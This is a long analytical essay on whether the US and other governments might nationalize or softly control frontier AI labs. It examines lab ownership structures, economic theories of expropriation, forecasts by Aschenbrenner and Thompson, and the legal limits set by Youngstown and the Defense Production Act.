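# Possible Nationalization of Frontier AI Labs and the Incentives of Their Private Controllers

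## What a private controller could lose to a government

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These three are private businesses, so founders, boards, trusts and shareholders decide what the labs build, who may use it and on what terms. Nationalization transfers ownership of a company, or decisive control over it, to a state. The US government has not nationalized an AI lab, but the models now have uses that states care about a great deal. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts press reports from June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese computer networks.

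Executives whom nationalization would displace have discussed it publicly, and Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* collected some of their remarks in March 2026. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had long thought a government project might be the better way to build artificial general intelligence, though nationalization did not look "super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that an industry which took office workers' jobs and snubbed the military would end up nationalized. Elon Musk replied, "Good point." These remarks are weak evidence of what anyone privately expects, but they show that the people in charge are aware of the risk.

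### Who controls a lab

A controller is a person or body able to decide what a lab builds, releases and permits. At SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok models, the controller is largely its founder, Elon Musk. The company's recent stock-market listing concentrated power with him, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary, so its parent company makes the final decisions. The research organisation Convergence Analysis (2024) points out in *Soft Nationalization* that Google, Microsoft and Meta have tied their labs closely to the rest of their business, which would make it awkward for a government to take over a lab without its parent company.

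Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the arrangement, drawing on the prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and the ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one "Class T" share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board.

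A government that bought every Anthropic Class A share on the market would own a large part of the company but could still lose every general shareholder vote. If it instead acquired the single Class T share, it would choose most of the directors. The founders seem to have considered that this share might change hands. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public-benefit purpose. It is less clear how far a corporate charter could restrain a government that also makes laws.

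### The rights that make up control

Votes are only part of what a controller holds. It helps to separate five rights:

- income from shares, through dividends or a rise in their price;
- appointment of the directors and managers who run the lab;
- custody of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run;
- release authority, the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available;
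- the power to refuse certain uses, which Anthropic exercised when it ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons in its dealings with the US military.

A government can take part of a private controller's income without taking control of the company. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Altman had floated giving US sovereign funds 5% of the leading AI companies. President Trump had already spoken warmly of making the public a partner, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, so 5% would have been worth over $42 billion. If those shares carried no votes, the same people would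 keep running the company. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, which The Decoder also describes, would give the government much more control. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the shares of the largest AI companies and give the government voting rights and board seats.

A government can take over the power to appoint a company's directors and executives while private investors keep their shares. *Soft Nationalization* cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies where the government took over this power in 2008.

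In mid-2026, Anthropic temporarily lost authority over the release of Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. The US government restricted access because officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review notes that they gave no evidence or specifics, and that Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had reportedly raised the concern. The government imposed the restrictions without buying shares or replacing managers. Moon reports that OpenAI faced a similar limit and could offer its GPT-5.6 preview only to approved partners.

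Unlike shares and board seats, model weights can be copied. If a government obtained a copy, the company would keep its own and could continue selling its service. But it would lose exclusivity and most of its power to refuse the government, which could run the model on its own machines without the company's permission.

### From reporting duties to seizure

Convergence Analysis proposed the term "soft nationalization" in August 2024 for a gradual takeover. It defines total nationalization as a government taking full ownership and control. Soft nationalization covers policy levers by which a government can increase its control over the direction, impact and applications of a private company or industry without taking full ownership. *Soft Nationalization* lists thirteen groups of levers and predicts that the US government will use them progressively as its security concerns grow, turning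 to total nationalization only as a last resort.

A priority order requires a company to serve the government ahead of its other customers. The main American basis for such orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950, and the newsletter writer jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, recalls how the government redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. A golden share gives its holder a veto over major decisions, regardless of how much of the company it represents.

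| Measure | What the state gains | What the controller keeps | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of safety tests and large computing clusters | All five rights | US executive order of 2023 | The Cairo Review |
| Early access | A chance to test a model before release | Formally, the decision to release | Voluntary 30-day review under the US order of June 2026 | The Cairo Review |
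| Conditional release | Power to delay, narrow or block a release | Shares, managers, income from permitted sales | Fable 5 restriction, 2026 | The Cairo Review |
| Priority orders | First call on what the company produces | Shares and managers | Medical supplies during Covid | jhallard |
| Minority shares | Income, and some votes if the shares carry them | Most votes and daily decisions | US stake in the chipmaker Intel | The Cairo Review |
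| Golden share | A veto over major decisions | Income and every other decision | Shares that states kept in privatized firms | *Soft Nationalization* |
| Majority ownership, full purchase or seizure | Appointments, and through them the remaining rights | Any minority holding, or whatever compensation the law requires | General Motors, 2009 (majority stake) | *Soft Nationalization* |

The order is approximate, since a 5% stake without votes looks more like nationalization than a licensing rule does but takes less from a controller. The Cairo Review expects Washington to move from visibility to conditional permission, and then to "operational integration", which would include classified development work and government priority over capacity. A formal takeover would become a serious option only if those steps disappointed the government, or after a crisis.

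Some early readers of *Soft Nationalization* objected that the term included ordinary regulation, which most American industries face without being called softly nationalized. Convergence Analysis conceded the point for many monitoring and oversight measures. A more useful test is whose decision stands when the company and the government disagree. A reporting duty leaves the decision with the company, while a rule requiring official approval for release gives it to the government. The voluntary review of June 2026 falls in between, because several executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches, regardless of the order's terms.

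### The veil of uncertainty

So a controller may come to doubt that they will still be making the decisions in a few years. The classic account of how such doubt affects a person's choice of rules is *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962). It considers a self-interested person who must choose how a group will make decisions before knowing what those decisions will be. This person cannot tell which side of later disputes they will be on, and expects to win some and lose others. A rule that favours one faction is therefore risky, since they may end up in the other. Self-interest leads them towards rules that serve the average member, much as players can agree on the rules of a game before it starts, when nobody knows whom a given rule will help.

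This condition is usually called the veil of uncertainty. The phrase does not appear in the 1962 chapter, but a section of Brennan and Buchanan's *The Reason of Rules* (1985) is headed "Veils of Ignorance and Uncertainty". The veil of ignorance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own place in society. Buchanan's veil refers to real uncertainty. Econlib gives the example of accident law, where people know a lot about themselves but not whether they will cause the next accident or suffer it.

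Buchanan and Tullock compare decision rules by two costs. Let N be the size of the group and Nₐ the number of members who must agree before it acts. The first cost, Cᵢ, is what person i expects to suffer from other people's decisions. It falls as Nₐ rises and reaches zero at Nₐ = N, where everyone has a veto. The second, Dᵢ, is the cost of reaching agreement. It rises with Nₐ, steeply near unanimity, because each holdout can demand concessions. The person prefers the rule that minimizes Cᵢ + Dᵢ. For decisions that could confiscate property, Buchanan and Tullock expect Cᵢ to stay high until nearly everyone must agree, so a rational owner will accept a lot of bargaining in exchange for protection.

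The founder of an AI company could lose it to a government, so they have a reason to want a high bar for nationalization. That risk does not yet give them a reason to accept limits on their own use of a model while they still control it.

The chapter also includes a qualification that matters for AI companies. Members of a dominant group who hold power would never, on purely economic grounds, choose rules that gave everyone else an equal part in government. The theory needs some movement between groups, so that today's winning coalition may not last. Nationalization would be that kind of movement, and it would affect people who otherwise have every reason to think their position is secure. Whether a controller who may be displaced has a selfish reason to support fair rules depends on how likely they think the loss is, how they expect to fare afterwards, and what else they could ask for.

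### Fair rules and other forms of protection

A controller worried about a government takeover could support neutral rules, which bind whoever controls advanced AI, whether a company or a government, and protect everyone else. Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons began as one company's terms for its customers. A law banning anyone from using AI for mass domestic surveillance would be a neutral rule, and it would still apply if the company changed owners.

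Another option is to support checks on the state, meaning limits that courts, legislatures or other bodies enforce on what a government may do with AI or to AI companies. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes several for when a government buys a stake in an AI company, all of which would restrict officials without requiring anything of the founders. A ring-fenced public fund would hold the shares, with its voting rights capped or suspended, and the government would get no special power to direct the models' outputs.

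The controller could also seek selective protection, a benefit reserved for particular controllers, such as a payout, an exemption or a political favour. Kalash warns that a public stake could become selective protection, since a government that owns part of a company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. The Decoder similarly argues that a close tie to the government just before a stock-market listing would also protect OpenAI from regulation. Proposals can combine these kinds of protection. Kalash wants the state's shareholding kept passive, which is a check on the state, and also wants liability and safety law to apply to the companies in full.

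Neutral rules, checks on the state, and payouts would have different effects if a government took over a lab. A neutral rule would bind whoever controls the lab, so it would now restrain the official in charge and protect everyone, including the ousted founder. A check on the state might have slowed the takeover and might limit the agency that now runs the lab, but it would not have restrained the founder beforehand. A payout would benefit only the founder.

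A controller's preference among these will depend partly on which right they mind losing. A founder who cares mainly about the value of the shares may be content with good compensation, which can replace lost income but not authority over releases or the power to refuse. A founder who cares how the model is used, or who fears the next holder might use it against them, needs rules that also bind the next holder.

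## Why governments might take over frontier AI, and why they might not

How much a lab's controller should worry about who holds it next depends on whether a takeover will happen. People who expect one point to national security, sovereignty, the weak position of an investor who has already built something valuable, and the public's claim to a share of the gains. Sceptics reply that a lab's staff can leave, frontier AI is expensive, and a government can usually get what it needs by contract.

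### A government project for national security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known forecast of a takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people. His reasoning goes like this:

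- AGI will soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, and a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war.
- Private labs cannot keep their model weights and research secrets from a determined foreign intelligence service.
- A chief executive or a nonprofit board should not command the most powerful weapon in the world, and competition tempts labs to cut corners on safety.
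- Only a government can provide the staff vetting, guarded data centres, chain of command and international agreements that superintelligence would require.
- Officials will see this once the evidence is strong enough, and will then act fast.

Most of this explains why a government ought to want control. Aschenbrenner also predicts that officials will come to want it, and he supports this with two precedents. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The government responded more slowly to the prospect of an atomic bomb. Einstein's letter to the president in 1939 led to a committee that achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after the American committee had ignored a British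 report on the bomb for months. But the government eventually acted in both cases, so we can't infer from them how often governments act in emergencies.

Aschenbrenner thought the labs might end up in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, or deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He did not insist on nationalization in the legal sense. This table compares his forecast with events up to the autumn of 2026.

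| Date forecast | What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened | Source for events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025–26 | AI earns big tech companies over $100 billion a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | Anthropic's annualized revenue neared $47 billion in May 2026 | Lichtenberg |
| No date | A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself | Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability | The Cairo Review |
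| No date | The discovery of Chinese infiltration at American labs causes a stir | Speculation that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos | The Cairo Review |
| About 2026–27 | Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | A draft Senate bill on superintelligence mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" | The Cairo Review |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site | The labs were still rivals, and the government relied on contracts, voluntary reviews and one release restriction | The Cairo Review |
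| 2028–29 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems | Not yet due | |
| 2030 | Superintelligence | Not yet due | |

Aschenbrenner was broadly right about the government's growing interest, but the merger had not happened. His dates run to 2028, so this doesn't refute him yet. A bigger problem is that his forecast is loose enough for a set of large defence contracts to count as a success. A better test would be whether the leading researchers work at a secure site under government direction, because ordinary procurement would not pass it.

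He also had a financial interest in the subject. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In August 2024, Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the claim of imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection matters less for the politics than it first appears to, because the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and officials restricted Fable 5, without any agreement that AGI was close.

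### Staff who can leave

A government that took over a lab to win a race would have to keep the lab ahead afterwards. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, doubts that it could. There is no settled method for building a leading model, so labs make expensive guesses under time pressure, and the knowledge of a handful of researchers can decide whether a lab leads or falls behind. Those researchers can move freely between labs because California lacks non-compete agreements, and money does little to hold them because many already have tens of millions of dollars. Meta recruited top researchers with pay packages in the tens of millions and still did not catch up, which suggests that part of a team's value lies in how its members work together.

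jhallard follows the damage through an invented dispute. The government wins access to one of Anthropic's existing models, which falls behind the frontier within a quarter. It then gets a newer model, finds that the model itself refuses some military and surveillance tasks, and forces the lab to retrain it. People stop working late. Three or four senior researchers leave in a month, investors begin to price in political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees the debts in return for board seats and finishes with control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

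Every step is plausible, but the argument only works if there are other labs for the staff to join and other products for customers to switch to. A government that absorbed all the American labs at once would remove most of those alternatives, but it would also lose the competition that had been driving progress. The strength of the objection also depends on what the government wants the model for. jhallard accepts that reliability matters more than the newest capabilities for many military uses, though not for cyberwarfare.

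Aschenbrenner also expects that AI will have automated the work of most lab employees by the time superintelligence arrives. If he is right, losing researchers would matter very little to a government by then. The risk that staff would leave therefore protects controllers most today, and will protect them less as models take over more of the research.

China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to controlling AI companies. The Cairo Review argues that it could compel them far more easily than the US government could, yet it mostly steers them through model registration, procurement, planning and the allocation of computing power. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Chinese policy documents strongly emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and supporting private firms, which suggests that officials share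 jhallard's worry. It could also mean that steering already gets them enough of what they want.

### Sovereignty and private power

A government might want control of even a secure, well-run lab. Ben Thompson argued this in early 2026 in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic had just refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The department had responded by announcing it would designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts.

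Thompson argues that laws bind people only where somebody can enforce them, and that some weapons change who can enforce what. The United States could bomb Iran, but attacking North Korea is far riskier because it has nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. If AI will matter as much as nuclear weapons, he argues, then a company that keeps the final say over its models is building a power base that could rival the US military, and the United States will not tolerate that. Unless Anthropic leaves decisions about military use to Congress and the president, he expects the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

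Neither future Thompson describes involves public ownership. A government that destroyed Anthropic would not gain a model, and one that forced out Amodei could leave every shareholder in place. Thompson most directly predicts that a lab will lose the power to refuse certain uses.

Many readers read the article as a defence of the government. Thompson told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that he had meant to describe how states behave and regretted not saying so. He thought the designation was probably too broad, and he wanted Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. But if legality is not the standard for what the military may do with a model, someone has to choose another, and in this case that would be a private executive.

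Noah Smith agrees with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, arguing from the state's monopoly on force. If a private militia could defeat the state, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Smith, who describes Amodei as a personal friend, thinks that whoever commanded an obedient superintelligence would in effect rule the world. He expects that as soon as frontier AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, any state will try to seize control of it in some way.

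Both writers treat commanding a weapon and refusing to sell one as the same kind of power. A company with an obedient superintelligence could threaten the state, but a company that only refuses to license its model for surveillance can't, as long as the state has another supplier. The United States had one. On the day the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI said it had agreed to let the Defense Department use its models in classified settings. Dean Ball, whose essay Smith quotes, thought the rational response was to cancel Anthropic's contract and say publicly that limits like Anthropic's were unacceptable.

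A contract is enough only while some capable lab will sign it. If one lab pulled far ahead, or if all the leading labs refused the same uses, the government would have to give way or use force. The department's behaviour also supports Thompson's argument. It chose to go further than cancellation, and Thompson told TBPN that he believed the goal was to hurt Anthropic. Still, he concedes that current models do not rival the US military, so a government that acted on his reasoning today would be relying on a projection of what future models could do.

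### Money and chips

Thompson thinks economics explains why frontier AI came from companies that sell to everyone, while nuclear weapons came from a government programme. On TBPN he recalled that Robert Noyce, in Intel's early days, agreed to sell chips to the government but would not design chips for it. The government's orders were guaranteed but small, and Noyce needed the largest possible market to recover design costs. AI companies have the same problem on a much larger scale. Thompson put government contracts in the single-digit billions of dollars and the industry's capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

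A government that owned a lab would therefore have to keep selling to the public or fund the lab itself. Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Congress could cover losses like these in an emergency, as the Covid spending shows, and Aschenbrenner assumes that it would appropriate trillions. Outside an emergency, officials have good reason to let private investors bear the cost while the government buys access.

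Nationalizing a lab would not give the US government control over its suppliers. The labs rely on chips from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, about 70 miles from the Chinese coast by Thompson's figure and outside American jurisdiction. Aschenbrenner partly answers this by calling for an alliance that would include Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain and Britain for Google DeepMind.

Other countries would also react. Thompson worries that if China lost access to advanced chips while the United States built very powerful AI, Beijing might start to see destroying TSMC as worthwhile. The Cairo Review expects each new tie between Washington and the labs to strengthen China's belief that the labs are part of an American security project. It also expects foreign customers to turn to open models, particularly Chinese ones, if American officials can interrupt a service at will. If a nationalized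 lab lost those customers, running it would cost the government even more.

### An investor's bargaining position

Companies that invest in foreign mines and oil fields have long faced the threat of nationalization. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called their predicament the obsolescing bargain. Before it builds anything, an investor has capital and expertise that the host country lacks and can take them elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is producing, the investor cannot move it, local staff have learned to run it, and the early risks that justified the terms have passed. The government then raises taxes, asks for shares or takes the mine.

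In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) tested a related idea on oil nationalizations worldwide between 1960 and 2006. They first modeled a government and a foreign-owned oil company that deal with each other over time. In the model, nationalization happens even though it is inefficient.

In a simplified version of the logic, let V be the value of an oil field when the company runs it, and S its value to the government when the government runs it. The company runs it better, so V is greater than S, and both sides would gain from a deal in which the company keeps the field and pays the government an amount between S and V. The deal fails because neither side can commit to it. The company cannot bind itself in advance to pay high taxes when the oil price jumps, because it would then prefer to keep the windfall, and the government cannot bind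 itself to leave the company alone.

Guriev and colleagues then analysed panel data, which follow the same countries over many years. They found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study, *Tseny na neft' i risk natsionalizatsii* (2008), reports that this held even with country fixed effects, which control for each country's permanent features by comparing it with itself over time. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded from the findings that high oil prices are less good for oil companies than they seem.

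A jump in the military or commercial value of AI would work like a high oil price, making the labs both richer and more tempting to take. Data centres also fit Vernon's account, since they are expensive and immovable once built. The models fit it badly. As Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), frontier models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, when a newer one appears. An oil field, by contrast, can produce for decades. A government that seized a lab would soon need the next model, so the lab regains some bargaining power with each generation.

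This protection would disappear if progress slowed so much that today's best model stayed useful for years, or if a model could build its successor with little human help. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on how close its models were getting to building their own successors. A government holding such a model would need the company much less. The leading labs have made building one their goal, and if they reach it, their controllers may no longer be useful to the state.

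The politics also differ, because the oil model assumes a foreign company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have American investors, employees and customers who vote. Weak institutions raised the risk for oil companies, but the United States has independent courts and long-established property rights. Ball doubts how much those rights still protect companies. He read the threat against Anthropic as a warning to every American company to do business on the government's terms or lose the business.

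The model is also relevant to Sam Altman's idea of giving the government shares in AI companies. A shareholder gains automatically when a company does well, so shares would let a lab make the kind of lasting promise that the oil company could not. But the government would still have no way to promise that it wouldn't demand more later.

### A public claim on the gains

Some supporters of nationalization care less about weapons than about who benefits from AI. Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the financial markets. They think this could happen because models are expensive and short-lived, the best ones perform similarly, and open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind give similar models away. They argue that the government should keep the labs going because growing use suggests they would still be useful to the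 public. Research and product work would move into something like a national laboratory, and computing would be run like an electricity or water utility.

Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run smaller public AI labs, and the US Congress oversees about $200 billion a year of research and development. Schneier and Sanders want no payout for executives or investors, and they want researchers' pay to match the civil service.

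The staff objection applies to that last proposal, since the best researchers have the most alternatives. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would go, but add that a market collapse might leave few private labs able to pay more, which is another reason their plan depends on a collapse. The collapse had not begun at Anthropic in June 2026, when Lichtenberg reported that the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. If the labs did collapse, taxpayers would take on costs that investors were no longer willing to pay. Schneier and Sanders would reduce those costs by ending the rival training runs.

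In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (November 2026), Spencer Ackerman calls on the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the AI companies without waiting for a collapse, and to pay the owners nothing. The US Constitution, however, requires compensation when the government takes private property. Readers had mistaken an earlier Ackerman column for a bailout plan, and one told him about the huge sums France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

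Ackerman's reasons for a takeover concern both distribution and sovereignty. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and he expects it to destroy office jobs much as deindustrialization destroyed factory jobs. But he leaves open whether the labs are building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and if it is fraud, a government would have little reason to seize them. Confiscation would also make it harder to keep the staff, because many of them own shares that would become worthless.

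Whether enough voters want any of this is a separate question. Karp warned of nationalization in March and was more definite by June 2026, when he said that the momentum was with people who wanted to nationalize the labs and that he had been telling technology leaders for six months "we're going to be nationalized". Lichtenberg reports this alongside more than 142,000 technology layoffs in 2026 and a fall of roughly 20% in employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 since its 2024 peak. These figures do not show that AI took the jobs, and Karp himself complains about companies that blame AI for layoffs they made for other reasons. He also has a commercial interest, since Palantir sells AI tools to the military and does better when the labs cooperate with it.

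The political signs are stronger than the employment figures. Steve Bannon, a prominent voice on the pro-Trump right, attacks AI companies on his programme for some of the same reasons as Senator Sanders on the left. But money might satisfy many of these critics. Trump predicted that if Americans shared in the companies' success, "they're going to like it better", as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*. A backlash over jobs and wealth could therefore lead to taxes or dividends and leave the controllers in charge of their labs.

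Adam Thierer prefers general measures of that sort in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He sees markets as a way to find out which ideas work. Under even partial public ownership, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and he expects innovation to suffer. This is a serious reason for governments not to nationalize AI labs, but a weaker reason to think that none will, since in Guriev and colleagues' model governments nationalize oil companies even when doing so is inefficient.

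### Whether the labs talked themselves into this

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames the chief executives. He thinks Altman and Amodei spent years describing AI's enormous risks, including mass unemployment, without explaining its benefits, and the public believed them. Both had started to retreat from their predictions about jobs by June 2026, as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Sacks thought it was too late to undo the damage, and Ma reports him saying that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He still opposed it because he feared that a government-run AI would rewrite history, watch Americans and make benefits conditional on approved behaviour, and that officials would turn it against conservatives.

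There is good evidence that people who want more state control use the labs' own words to argue for it. Thompson builds on Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons, and Ackerman cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the main premise behind state control when it judged Mythos too dangerous for general release.

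It is harder to show that silence would have protected the labs. If Mythos can find serious weaknesses in computer networks, the National Security Agency would have wanted it whatever Anthropic said in public. The warnings probably influenced when officials took notice and how voters felt. Sacks's charge is most convincing on jobs, where the executives made forecasts that they later softened. If controllers conclude that honesty about danger invites a takeover, they have a selfish reason to tell the public less, which would be bad for everyone else.

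### Triggers and forecasts

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards running parts of a lab's work, or towards a formal takeover:

- a model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer says that general release would be unsafe;
- regulators learn too late about a major training run, a jump in capability or a deployment, or cannot evaluate it independently;
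- the military comes to depend on frontier models for cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of attack;
- a rival surprises the United States, for example with a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that it has combined frontier models with military systems in a threatening way.

Mythos was an early case of a model crossing such a threshold. The military was also becoming more dependent on AI. Officials monitoring the seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, had Anthropic's model Claude on their screens, according to a Semafor report that Stratechery quotes. But the Pentagon was willing to drop Anthropic soon afterwards, so it evidently thought it could replace the company.

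Controllers can make some of these triggers less likely, though no lab can prevent a Chinese breakthrough. A lab that tells officials early about its training runs and lets them test its models is less likely to give them an unwelcome surprise, so even a controller who dislikes regulation has a reason to accept reporting duties.

People who predict a takeover mean different things by it. Aschenbrenner expects a government project by 2028 that might work through contractors. Karp says "nationalized" and gives no date. Smith expects states to try to seize control "in some way". The Cairo Review argues that the United States is not close to formal nationalization, partly because a direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It gives as the most likely result privately owned labs that operate much like defence contractors,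 unless a sudden leap in capability changes the politics.

None of these forecasts includes a probability, so they can't be used to quantify the risk. All of them predict that governments will want more say over how people use the most capable models, and they differ mainly on who will own the companies. This evidence suggests that, in the next few years, a controller is more likely to lose authority over particular releases and military uses than to lose their shares.

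## What US law lets the government take, and what owners would keep

American law makes it easier for the government to direct a lab than to own one. Congress has given presidents several powers over private companies, most of which change what a company may sell, to whom, or in what order, but not who owns it. If the government does take property, the Constitution entitles the owner to payment, but it gives the person who controls a company no comparable right to keep running it.

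### A president needs a statute

In April 1952, hours before a strike that would have shut most American steel mills during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of them. The companies' executives stayed in their jobs but had to run the mills for the government. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized this seizure. Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes in 1947 and decided against it.

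Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, weakest when Congress had opposed it, and uncertain when Congress had been silent. A president who seized a lab by decree would therefore probably lose in court, but *Youngstown* does not limit what Congress can authorize.

Black noted that two statutes allowed seizures, and that the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Congress let the first, the part of the Defense Production Act on requisitioning property, lapse in 1953. Ackerman calls on the government to confiscate the AI companies under that Act, but it has not contained this power for more than seventy years. The second, a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still law. It lets the president order supplies from a plant and take possession of the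 plant if its owner refuses, in return for fair compensation. But it covers only articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, so it would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can subscribe to.

The steel companies got their mills back in less than two months, still in working order. Officials who held a lab for that long could copy its weights, and no court order could reliably undo that.

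### The Defense Production Act

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, though Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week. The Act was still in force that autumn under a short extension. Congress has always set an expiry date for it, and the previous one was 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted in August, moved the date to 11 December, and President Trump signed the resulting funding law on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he invoked the Act again on 22 October, which suggests that it had not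 lapsed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that never expire and will remain in force if Congress misses the December deadline. They include the sections on voluntary agreements with industry and on reviewing foreign investment, but not the power to compel a company to do business.

That power is in Title I, and the president can use it when he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes its two parts in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The first is the priority order, which Rozenshtein considers well established for services that other customers can also buy. The government could also use priority orders on cloud companies and chip suppliers to claim computing capacity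 that a lab had reserved for itself. A supplier that delays other customers to obey an order does not owe them damages.

The second part lets the president require a company to accept contracts, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power during the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper. Officials have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without causing appreciable hardship.

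Neither part lets the government conscript a lab's staff. Title I excludes employment contracts from priority orders, so the government could compel Anthropic to serve it but could not compel a particular researcher to stay there.

### Where lawyers disagree about compulsion

A lab's usage terms are harder to classify. Suppose the government wants an existing model without the contract terms that rule out mass surveillance. Officials could argue that they are ordering the same product, with the same weights, on different terms. The company could answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version. The regulations help the company a little, since by default it may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can override both defaults, and the allocation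 power expressly covers conditions. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government.

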